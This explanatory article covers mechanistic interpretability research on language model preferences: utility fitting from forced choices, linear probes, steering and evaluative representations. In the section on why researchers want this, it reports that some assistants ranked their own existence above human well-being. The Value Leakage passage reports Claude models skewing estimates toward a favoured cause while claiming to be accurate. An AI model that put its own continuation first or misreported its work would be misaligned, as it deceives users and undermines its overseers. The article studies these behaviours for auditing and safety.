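# Mechanistic interpretability for explaining and controlling the preferences of language models

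## What a model's preference is, and what can be read and changed inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose some tasks, outcomes and gambles over others more consistently than chance would explain. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside these models. Researchers have recently used it to investigate what inside a model produces these choices and whether editing the model's internal activity can change them.

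Suppose we ask a model whether it would rather (A) debug a short program or (B) write a product description, and tell it to reply with the letter. It replies "A".

### What "prefers" means

A preference is a stable tendency of a model, in a given context, to choose one option over another. A single reply of "A" is weak evidence of a preference. The model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first, and since chatbots usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution, the next run could produce "B". Showing that a model prefers debugging therefore requires repeated runs in which it consistently chooses debugging, with the options presented in both orders. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, swapped the order within each pair, and recorded how often the models chose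 each option. They then fitted a utility score to every option so that differences between the scores predict the choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone rates X above Y. Because the rating is comparative, a model that picks debugging over copywriting may still rate both low. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. The definition of preference as a stable tendency matches Samuelson's approach in measuring preference by choices. It leaves open whether anything in the model corresponds to an evaluation, and answering that requires looking inside the model.

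Human preference data are often confused with a model's own preferences. Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons in which people say which of two responses they prefer, and often train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating a reward model with the language model's own values. The comparisons record what people thought of some text. They may well have helped cause the model's preference for debugging, but an annotator who preferred a short product description to a long one was not judging whether the model should prefer debugging to writing product descriptions.

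A model's preference is distinct from what the model says about itself. A model asked whether it has favourite tasks may reply that it is happy to help with anything, and then pick debugging nine times in ten. What a model says it prefers, or says it is trading off, is a stated preference, while what researchers infer from its choices is a revealed preference. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Mazeika and colleagues class their own method as stated preference, because their prompt asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot, and nothing follows from the answer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, which is closer to what economists mean by "revealed". Both methods have the model pick from a pair, so it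 is simplest to count both as revealed preference, although a pick between imagined outcomes has no consequences for the model.

"Desire" can also mean something felt. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* uses "sentience" for the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. A stable tendency to pick debugging doesn't imply this capacity, since a chess engine also has stable tendencies. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses theories on which only "genuine" desires bear on welfare. If genuine desire requires conscious experience, then on these theories an AI system without such experience might have desires of some kind but no welfare.

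### From prompt to letter

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at the end of the prompt can come to hold something about debugging. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

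new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running total that layers add to at each token, and an activation is the vector at one token and one layer. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can examine what a given layer contributed or add an extra vector.

At the last token of the prompt the model has to produce its reply. It multiplies the final activation, after some rescaling, by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Only two tokens matter for the choice between debugging and copywriting. Write z(A) and z(B) for their logits and set all other tokens aside. The probability p of the reply "A" is then

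p = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B)), so that ln(p / (1 − p)) = z(A) − z(B)

The log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equals the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95% and 4 gives 98%. Increasing the gap by one adds 23 percentage points when it starts at 0 but only three when it starts at 3, so log-odds is a fairer scale than probability for comparing the effects of different edits.

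In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced how models select a letter when answering multiple-choice questions. One to three middle layers, mainly through their attention, determine at the last token which letter the model will choose. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, this happens chiefly in layer 24. Later layers then raise that letter's probability. When the team labeled the choices Q, Z, R and X, some models at first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers.

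Unlike these questions, a choice between two tasks has no correct answer, so it is only a plausible assumption that the preference for debugging reaches the letter "A" by the same route. The finding does suggest that a change in the reply from "A" to "B" can be misread as a change of preference. Debugging might have become less attractive to the model, but something might instead have disturbed how the model matches options to letters. Swapping the order of the options distinguishes the two cases, because an edit that merely pushes towards the letter B will favour debugging when debugging is option B.

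### Directions, probes and edits

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses an activation with three, x = (2, −1, 3). A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, such as w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). How far an activation lies along a direction may encode a property, such as how favourable an option is. The dot product measures this by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

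0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

A linear probe is a weighted sum of this kind, whose weights researchers fit on many examples to predict a label or a score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict utility scores, and they call its weights the preference vector. Zhang and colleagues caution that a probe may decode information that the model never uses.

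Steering means adding a chosen vector to activations while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Adding 2w, which is (1.2, 0, 1.6), to the toy activation gives (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the probe's reading from 3.6 to 5.6. Researchers usually express the strength of steering as a coefficient, the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. The toy activation has length √14, about 3.74, so adding a vector of length 2 gives a coefficient of about 0.53. The main steering results of Gilg and colleagues use coefficients no larger than 0.06, which in the toy case would mean adding a vector of length 0.22 at most. Adding a multiple of w always changes the probe's reading, but whether the model's choice also changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation.

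Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, to see whether the output changes to match. For example, the model replies "A" when debugging is in slot A, and "B" when the tasks are swapped. The researcher repeats the original run but overwrites the last token's activation, at one layer, with the value saved from the swapped run. If the reply turns into "B", that activation carried the selected letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues identified layer 24 by patching each layer in turn. A patched value at least comes from the model's own processing of some prompt, whereas a steering vector can push an activation to values that no prompt would produce.

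A single entry of an activation seldom has one meaning, because networks pack more properties into an activation than it has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has entries. Each feature is a direction, often active on a recognisable topic or function, so an SAE might split an activation from the debugging task into one feature for program code and another for error messages. Unlike a probe, which is trained to detect a property the researcher has chosen, an SAE learns features that the researcher must interpret afterwards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call work that starts from a concept "concept-based interpretability" and work that starts from the network's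 parts "reverse engineering".

A persona is the character a model is enacting, by default the helpful assistant. A prompt can replace it with another. Gilg and colleagues also tested other personas, including an "evil" one whose preferences tend to run against the assistant's. The same model may therefore favour debugging under one persona and avoid it under another, so the persona is part of the "given context" in the definition of preference.

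### Explaining a choice and controlling it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divided work on a model's internal representations into reading them and controlling them, and studied utility among other concepts. Work on preferences can be divided the same way, and success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network's decisions to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach a practical goal. Gilg and colleagues give a more exact test for preferences. An explanation must identify an internal quantity that predicts the model's choice, changes when the model's valuation of the options changes, and changes the choice when edited. They call such a quantity an evaluative representation. It represents how favourable an option is to the model in its current context,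 whereas a descriptive representation represents what the option is like. In their example, a model may represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

Suppose a probe only detects program code. If a model prefers coding tasks, the probe will predict fairly well when it chooses debugging. If the prompt then says that the model hates programming, the model switches to the product description, but the probe's reading for the debugging task stays the same, so the probe fails the test. Even a quantity that tracks every such switch might have no effect on the choices, just as a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level without changing it. To rule this out, one has to edit the quantity and see whether the choices change.

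A quantity that meets all three conditions may not be the only one that does. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that tracked preferences on tasks like those used in training, and they claim only that an evaluative representation exists. All three conditions held on just one of their two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B. On Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices and followed changes in valuation, but steering with it had no comparable effect.

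To control a preference, an edit must have predictable, adjustable and consistent effects. Suppose a model chooses debugging over another task 90% of the time, and a developer wants an even split. The edit must lower the log-odds of choosing debugging by 2.2. The developer must be able to predict which coefficient, or edit strength, will do this before trying it on users. Intermediate coefficients must also have intermediate effects, since an edit that switches the model from always debugging to never debugging can't produce an even split. Finally, the same coefficient must have the same effect when the options are reordered or reworded, when the model takes on another persona, and late in a long conversation. An edit could be predictable and adjustable on one pair of tasks but fail to have consistent effects everywhere else.

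A plain instruction to favour writing tasks may control a model's choice very well without explaining anything about it. The Qwen probe, by contrast, predicts the choice but provides no way to control it.

### Why researchers want this

The most practical reason to look for preferences inside a model is auditing. Models now act for people, for example by writing software or handling purchases, so a model's preference for some options has effects that the user never asked for. An auditor who questions the model gets only its self-description. Measuring the preference from the model's activations would provide further evidence, if the measurement passes the tests for an explanation.

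Some preferences need correcting. Mazeika and colleagues report that even after the usual safety training, some assistants placed their own existence above human well-being in forced choices, and some were set against particular individuals. They argue that developers should intervene on a model's values as well as its outputs. In a case study, they moved a model's utilities towards those of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias. The forced-choice results matter less if choices between hypothetical outcomes don't predict how a model acts.

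The moral status of AI systems is another reason to study how models represent preferences. Some theories of consciousness hold that evaluative representations are necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. On those theories, finding such a representation in a language model would remove one reason to deny that it could have these experiences, but would not prove that it does. Gilg and colleagues give this as a motive for their work, but do not take their results to show that models feel anything. They add that a being for which things can go well or badly seems to need broadly consistent preferences, so a persona is a more likely candidate than the model that enacts it.

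## Measuring a preference from the model's choices

To measure how strongly a model prefers debugging to writing a product description, researchers need many of its choices and a way to turn them into numbers. They build a pool of options, have the model choose between pairs of them, fit utility scores to those choices, and test the scores on pairs they left out of the fit.

### Collecting the choices

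A utility score ranks an option only against the rest of its pool, so a pool of only programming tasks could not show that a model likes programming. Mazeika and colleagues used a broad pool of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used four narrower pools of 136 to 168 options each. Three covered lives saved, divided by religion, country and animal species respectively, and the fourth covered political policies.

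The model then receives two options and must reply with only "A" or "B". This forced choice prevents it from evading the question, but also from answering that the options are equally good.

Asking about every pair takes many queries when the pool of outcomes is large. A pool of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues usually ran each prompt ten times, so covering every pair in both orders would take about 2.5 million replies per model. They instead started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted provisional scores. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far, since a comparison adds little when the answer is already clear, as with a kayak and an asteroid impact. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate scores than choosing pairs at random.

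The benefit of repeating a question depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 1, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the model picks "A" or "B" with the probabilities it computed, so repeating the question gives an estimate of those probabilities. Zhou and Ackerman used temperature 0, at which the model always gives its most probable reply. Each pair then has only three possible results: one option wins in both orders, the other does, or each wins once. Researchers therefore have to estimate the strength of a preference from how the two options fare against the rest of the pool.

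The counts in this running example are invented. The model picks debugging in 45 of 50 runs (90%) when it is listed first and in 28 of 50 runs (56%) when it is listed second. Overall, it picks debugging in 73 of 100 runs.

### Turning choices into scores

The simplest way to convert such proportions into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option x a single number u(x) and sets the probability of choosing x over y to

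P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the scores. For debugging, the log-odds are ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0, so debugging scores about 1.0 higher than the product description. Only differences matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, treats an option's utility as varying from one occasion to the next. The utility of x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the option with the higher utility on that occasion wins:

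P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The extra parameter σ allows for some options being treated less consistently than others by the language model. If both tasks have a σ of 1, a choice rate of 73% gives a difference in means of 0.87, where Bradley-Terry gave 1.0. The two statistical models describe the same choices in different units, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

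Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the Bradley-Terry curve on another scale:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(x) − R(y)) / 400))

A difference of 1.0 in log-odds is about 174 Elo points. Elo differs from Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fits mainly in how it calculates ratings. After each comparison, x's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted probability of a win, and K sets the step size. If debugging and the product description start with equal ratings and K is 32, a win for debugging raises its rating by 16 points and lowers the product description's by 16. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but a language model's weights stay fixed while researchers question it. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fits normally use all the comparisons at once and find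 the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The scores become informative when they predict a comparison that wasn't used to fit them. If debugging scores 1.0 above the product description, and the product description scores 1.0 above a third task, translating a recipe, then debugging scores 2.0 above translation, and the model should choose debugging over translation about 88% of the time.

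Suppose that debugging wins only 60 of 100 runs against translation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of 88% would produce between about 82 and 94 wins 95% of the time. The ranking is still consistent, since debugging beats both other tasks and translation loses to both, but the sizes of the preferences are not. The two smaller steps imply log-odds of 2.0 between first and last, and the observed value is 0.4. The best Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, missing every observed figure by more than ten points. Thurstone's model has extra parameters, but if the two smaller steps are each 73%, no choice of means and standard deviations can bring debugging's rate against translation below 73%. The model may be judging different pairs on different grounds, which one number per task can't represent.

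Zhou and Ackerman tested their scores on the 5% of pairs they had kept out of the fit. Across seven models and four pools, the option with the higher score won in 94.4% of these pairs on average, and in 88.9% in the worst case. This accuracy measures only whether the scores predict the winner, not how often it wins. In the three-task example, a fit to the first two pairs would predict that debugging beats translation, and that prediction would count as fully correct even if the model chose debugging only 60% of the time. Anyone who wants to shift a preference by a set amount should also compare the predicted proportions with the observed ones.

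### Coherence and model size

Mazeika and colleagues compared models, including open ones with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models chose more decisively, and their choices fit a set of utility scores more closely.

The models' preferences also became more transitive. A model violates transitivity when it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the estimated rate fell below 1%.

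Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models have the expected-utility property, meaning that their utility for a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, then a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. The researchers estimated each gamble's utility from the models' choices and compared it with this average. They also tried events whose probabilities the model had to work out, such as a party winning an election with any of several candidates. The mismatch shrank with capability for both kinds of gamble. For events without stated probabilities, the mismatch's correlation with MMLU scores was −0.68, so the trend is clear but some models don't follow it.

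The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than more A-or-B questions would provide, because the model has to produce the answer itself, but its answer is still only a claim about what it would do.

The study's most widely discussed figures are its exchange rates, such as the estimate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this rate without asking the model to make that trade. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people, then worked out which numbers of people had equal utility. If two countries share the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to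 the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a slope of 0.5, a utility gap of only 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one. The calculation therefore magnifies small differences in utility, including any caused by how the researchers asked the questions.

### Order, wording and context

In the running example, the log-odds of choosing debugging are 2.2 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, that amount is about 1.0 and the preference itself is about 1.2. Averaging the two percentages gave a slightly lower preference, 1.0, because the probability curve flattens as it nears 100%. Either way, position matters almost as much as the tasks do, and testing only one order would have given a preference twice as strong or close to zero.

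Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as indifference in a forced choice, not as evidence that such scores measure the question format more than the model. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum fell to $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defaulted to "B" instead. Averaging over both orders turns these replies into a 50–50 split, which made the utility scores better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

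The evidence supports averaging, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent. A fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, since only a strong preference for the money would overcome it. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" every time, and averaging would then hide a real preference. Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, where a model makes them available, would help to distinguish indifference from a weak preference.

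The same researchers tested whether wording affected the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling and punctuation, rephrased the request, replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The resulting scores correlated strongly with the originals in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the rankings are unlikely to be an accident of one phrasing. But every test still forced the model to choose. A model that would rate two lives as equally valuable if it had that option may still favour one slightly when it has to pick, and the exchange-rate calculation can turn that slight difference into a large ratio.

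Changes to the situation have larger effects than changes to the wording. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt described the purchase in terms of pleasure rather than function. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. People also respond to such cues, so this behaviour needn't be irrational, but it does mean that a utility score is specific to the context in which researchers measured it.

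### Recovering trade-offs under uncertainty

When a model is uncertain about the outcome of its choice, the choice depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. A model may diagnose a disease because it has a strong preference against missing cases, or because it believes the patient is probably ill. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated beliefs from preferences by asking about them in separate prompts.

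They gave the models descriptions of patients from four medical areas: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. One prompt asked for the probability p that the patient had the condition. Another asked for a decision, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, ruling out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and deferring has a fixed cost. They assumed a logit model, in which cheaper actions are more probable:

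P(action) = e^(−expected cost of the action) / (sum of the same term over all three actions)

With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with negative expected cost as the utility. Multiplying all the costs and the randomness in the choices by the same factor would not change the choice probabilities, so the data determine only the ratios between costs.

Suppose that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and ignore deferral. Diagnosing is cheaper when

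(1 − p) × 1 < p × 4, that is, when p > 0.2

A model with these costs should diagnose a patient whose probability of illness is 0.25. The fit estimates the costs from the model's decisions. If the model switches from ruling out to diagnosing at a probability of around 0.2, the fit estimates that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. If the model can also defer, at half the cost of a false alarm, it should rule the disease out below 0.125, defer between 0.125 and 0.5, and diagnose above 0.5.

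The method depends on the probabilities the model reports. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted these probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. These checks cover only random error, and the estimated costs would still be wrong if a model consistently reported higher probabilities than it acted on.

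To measure consistency, the researchers used the reported probability and the fitted costs to calculate which action had the lowest expected cost for each patient, then counted how often the model had chosen it. They also asked each model to state its own costs, both for the medical area in general and for individual patients, and repeated the count with those stated costs.

| Model | Match with revealed costs | Match with costs stated in general | Match with costs stated for the patient |
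|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

All the models tended to state that misses were worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied, and GPT-5 also overstated how bad deferring was by comparison. For example, a model might state that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but decide as if it were four times as bad. By its stated ratio, it should diagnose any patient whose chance of illness is above 9%, but it would rule out the disease in a patient with a 15% chance.

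Part of the advantage of the revealed costs is built in, because the researchers chose them to fit these same decisions. For Llama the advantage almost disappears, and on the heart-disease cases its stated costs for individual patients matched 68% of decisions, while its revealed costs matched 50%. A high match also doesn't always show that a model weighs misses against false alarms. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a near-zero cost of deferral is enough to explain. Including a probability in the decision prompt made the models less inclined to defer, so even these cost ratios depend on the context. Still, the large gaps for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1 are good evidence that asking a model about its trade-offs can't replace measuring them.

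### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

People usually make an effort to get what they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models also make an effort to get the outcomes they choose. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own utility scores, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the promise.

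Text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), an advantage of 0.05 in log-odds. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Text written after an appeal to the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time against text from the same prompt without the appeal, an advantage of 1.2 in log-odds, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably.

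The test that gave the null result could have detected an effect, because the appeal led the models to write better texts and the judges noticed. The models also weren't already doing their best for every outcome, since texts written for preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary texts that the appeal had improved on. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to better texts, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

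It is less clear whether the models took the promise seriously, since it is hard to believe that a sponsor will save a thousand lives if an essay wins. Zhou and Ackerman found that models in the same kind of competition wrote worse texts when the promised outcome was harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no outcome attached. The models therefore took some account of what the prize was. But developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, so a model could hold back on a harmful project even if it doubted that the prize was real.

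Other experiments have found that preferences affect behaviour outside direct choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates at least somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure until it landed on that side, while insisting that they were being accurate. When asked to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user, many models more often picked the one they had elsewhere said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

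These findings don't directly contradict the writing experiment. In the giraffe task, the model's number determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of winning a contest. Preferences may influence behaviour mainly when the output determines the outcome, although no experiment has yet varied this factor alone.

Preferences measured with direct questions can also fail to predict other kinds of decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their play in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the play did.

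The choices still count as preferences in the sense of a stable tendency, because the scores predict choices that were not used to fit them, which would be impossible if the answers were random. The writing experiment undermines the further claim that the scores measure goals a model will work towards. Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable up to a point, but the biased giraffe estimates show that a preference can distort a model's work without making it try harder. In the running example, a lead of 1.0 predicts that the model will pick debugging in about 73 of 100 such choices, but gives no reason to expect better work on the debugging than on the product description.

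## Reading the preference from the model's activations

Utility scores describe a model's choices but don't show what inside the model produced them. Researchers look for an internal counterpart to the scores by training a linear probe to predict them from the model's activations. They then have to check whether the probe is detecting how the model values a task or only what the task is about.

### Training the probe

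Gilg and colleagues started from 6,000 tasks in five public collections, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose between pairs of these tasks, and the researchers used the choices to estimate a utility score for each task. They then gave the model each task by itself and saved the activation. The probe therefore has to predict how a task compares with others in the model's choices, using an activation computed from that task alone.

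Gilg and colleagues also had to choose which token and layer to read the activation from. The activation at a token can't reflect the words that follow it, so they chose a token between the end of the request and the start of the reply, after the whole task. For Gemma they used the marker that ends the user's turn, and for Qwen the last token before the reply. On Gemma, probes at each of the positions between request and reply did about equally well, and clearly better than a probe on the average activation over the task's own words.

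The choice of layer mattered more. At Gemma's second layer, a probe's predictions already correlated at about 0.6 with the utility scores. The correlation rose until about layer 26 of 62, stayed level until layer 35 and then slowly declined. Probes trained at different layers from 26 onwards also pointed in similar directions to each other, and in very different directions from probes trained at early layers. Gilg and colleagues read Gemma's preferences mainly at layer 32.

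For a task with activation x, the probe predicts a score of w·x + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where μᵢ is the utility score of task i and xᵢ is its activation. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. The second term is needed because Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries and the researchers fitted the probe to only 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, an unpenalised probe could match every training score exactly, measurement errors included, and then fail on new tasks.

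To see the effect of α, suppose the activations have a single entry, which is 1 for debugging and −1 for the product description, and the tasks' scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The formula gives b = 0 and w = 1/(2 + α). Raising α from 0 to 2 lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, so the predicted gap between the tasks falls from its true value of 1.0 to 0.5. Ridge probes tend to understate differences in this way, so researchers usually judge them by correlation, which ignores scale.

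Gilg and colleagues used 1,000 further tasks to choose α and the last 1,000 to test the probe. The exact value of α made little difference. At layer 32, the correlation on the tuning tasks stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 as α rose from 1,000 to about 21,500.

The test scores came from a separate run of choices. If the training and test scores came from the same run, they would share some errors, because a chance win for one task lowers the scores of the tasks it beat. Reproducing those errors would then improve the probe's measured performance.

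Carelessly separating training and test data can greatly inflate a probe's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) trained probes on the activations of Ouro, a small model that runs the same layers four times for every token, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the study reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe. Its data contained every pair twice, once as the difference between the two replies' activations and once with the sign reversed, and a random split put one copy of many pairs in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe that classifies one copy correctly automatically classifies the other correctly. The corrected accuracy is 61.5%.

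### How well the probes predict

In 2023 Zou and colleagues found a direction for utility, meaning how much happiness a described situation contains. A model can represent that without preferring the situation. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained probes on the models' own choices, predicting the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and in the largest they were nearly as accurate as scores fitted to each outcome directly.

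Gilg and colleagues report that their predictions for new tasks correlated with the utility scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for, about 75% and 89%. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and predicted the scores in each topic after training on the other 13. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

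*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, reports that a probe with a correlation of 0.86 identified the task Gemma would choose in 77% of pairs. Some of the errors come from imprecision in the scores, since repeating the whole measurement gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.94.

Refusals are another source of error. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe reached 0.92 overall but did poorly on safety-related topics. The model refused about 35% of the harmful requests, which probably distorted their scores. The probe did better on these topics when it was trained without them, which suggests the cause was bad scores more than a failure to generalise.

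The preference vector also depends somewhat on which tasks are used to train the probe. Gilg and colleagues retrained the Gemma probe five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The similarity was 0.96 without one collection of harmful requests, but only 0.71 without a collection of everyday instructions.

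### Valuation or subject matter

Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that detected only subject matter would predict many of its choices. Models do represent subject matter in a form that probes can detect. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including curiosity and courage. The probes also responded to stories about concrete events involving those values. They detect that a text concerns curiosity, but this doesn't show whether the model favours curiosity.

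The results on unseen topics are a partial answer, because a detector for mathematics can't help rank recipes. But some descriptive properties, such as being harmful or tedious, apply across topics. Gilg and colleagues trained a comparison probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors for uses such as search. The encoder represents what a task says but does not choose between tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a wider margin on unseen topics.

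The strength of this evidence depends on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used a much smaller encoder, whose probe reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's probe. Some of that gap may have arisen because the smaller encoder represented the text poorly. The later comparison is fairer because it uses an encoder with 8 billion parameters. Even this encoder may carry some evaluative information, since its probe learned from the same utility scores and ordinary language contains many hints about what is pleasant or harmful.

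A more direct test changes the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured how much more or less often the model chose each task and how far the probe's score moved. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95, and the result held on both models. A probe that detected only the subject of a task would not have produced this correlation.

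The probe might still be responding only to whether a task mentions something the prompt has praised. The researchers tested this with prompts that give the model reasons both to like and to dislike the same task. One prompt describes the model as loving cheese and finding mathematics tedious, and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. Nothing in the prompt determines which preference should take priority. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's output still correlated with changes in choice at 0.88, which makes the simpler explanation less likely.

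The smallest edit changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model would play. In one version the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in another the character found them painfully dull. Because both versions mention the talks, a probe that only matched topics would respond to both. When the researchers compared the two versions, the probe ranked the relevant task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A random ranking would put it first in about one case in 50. The probe was worse at predicting how much each task's chances would shift, with a correlation of about 0.62 across all tasks.

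### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

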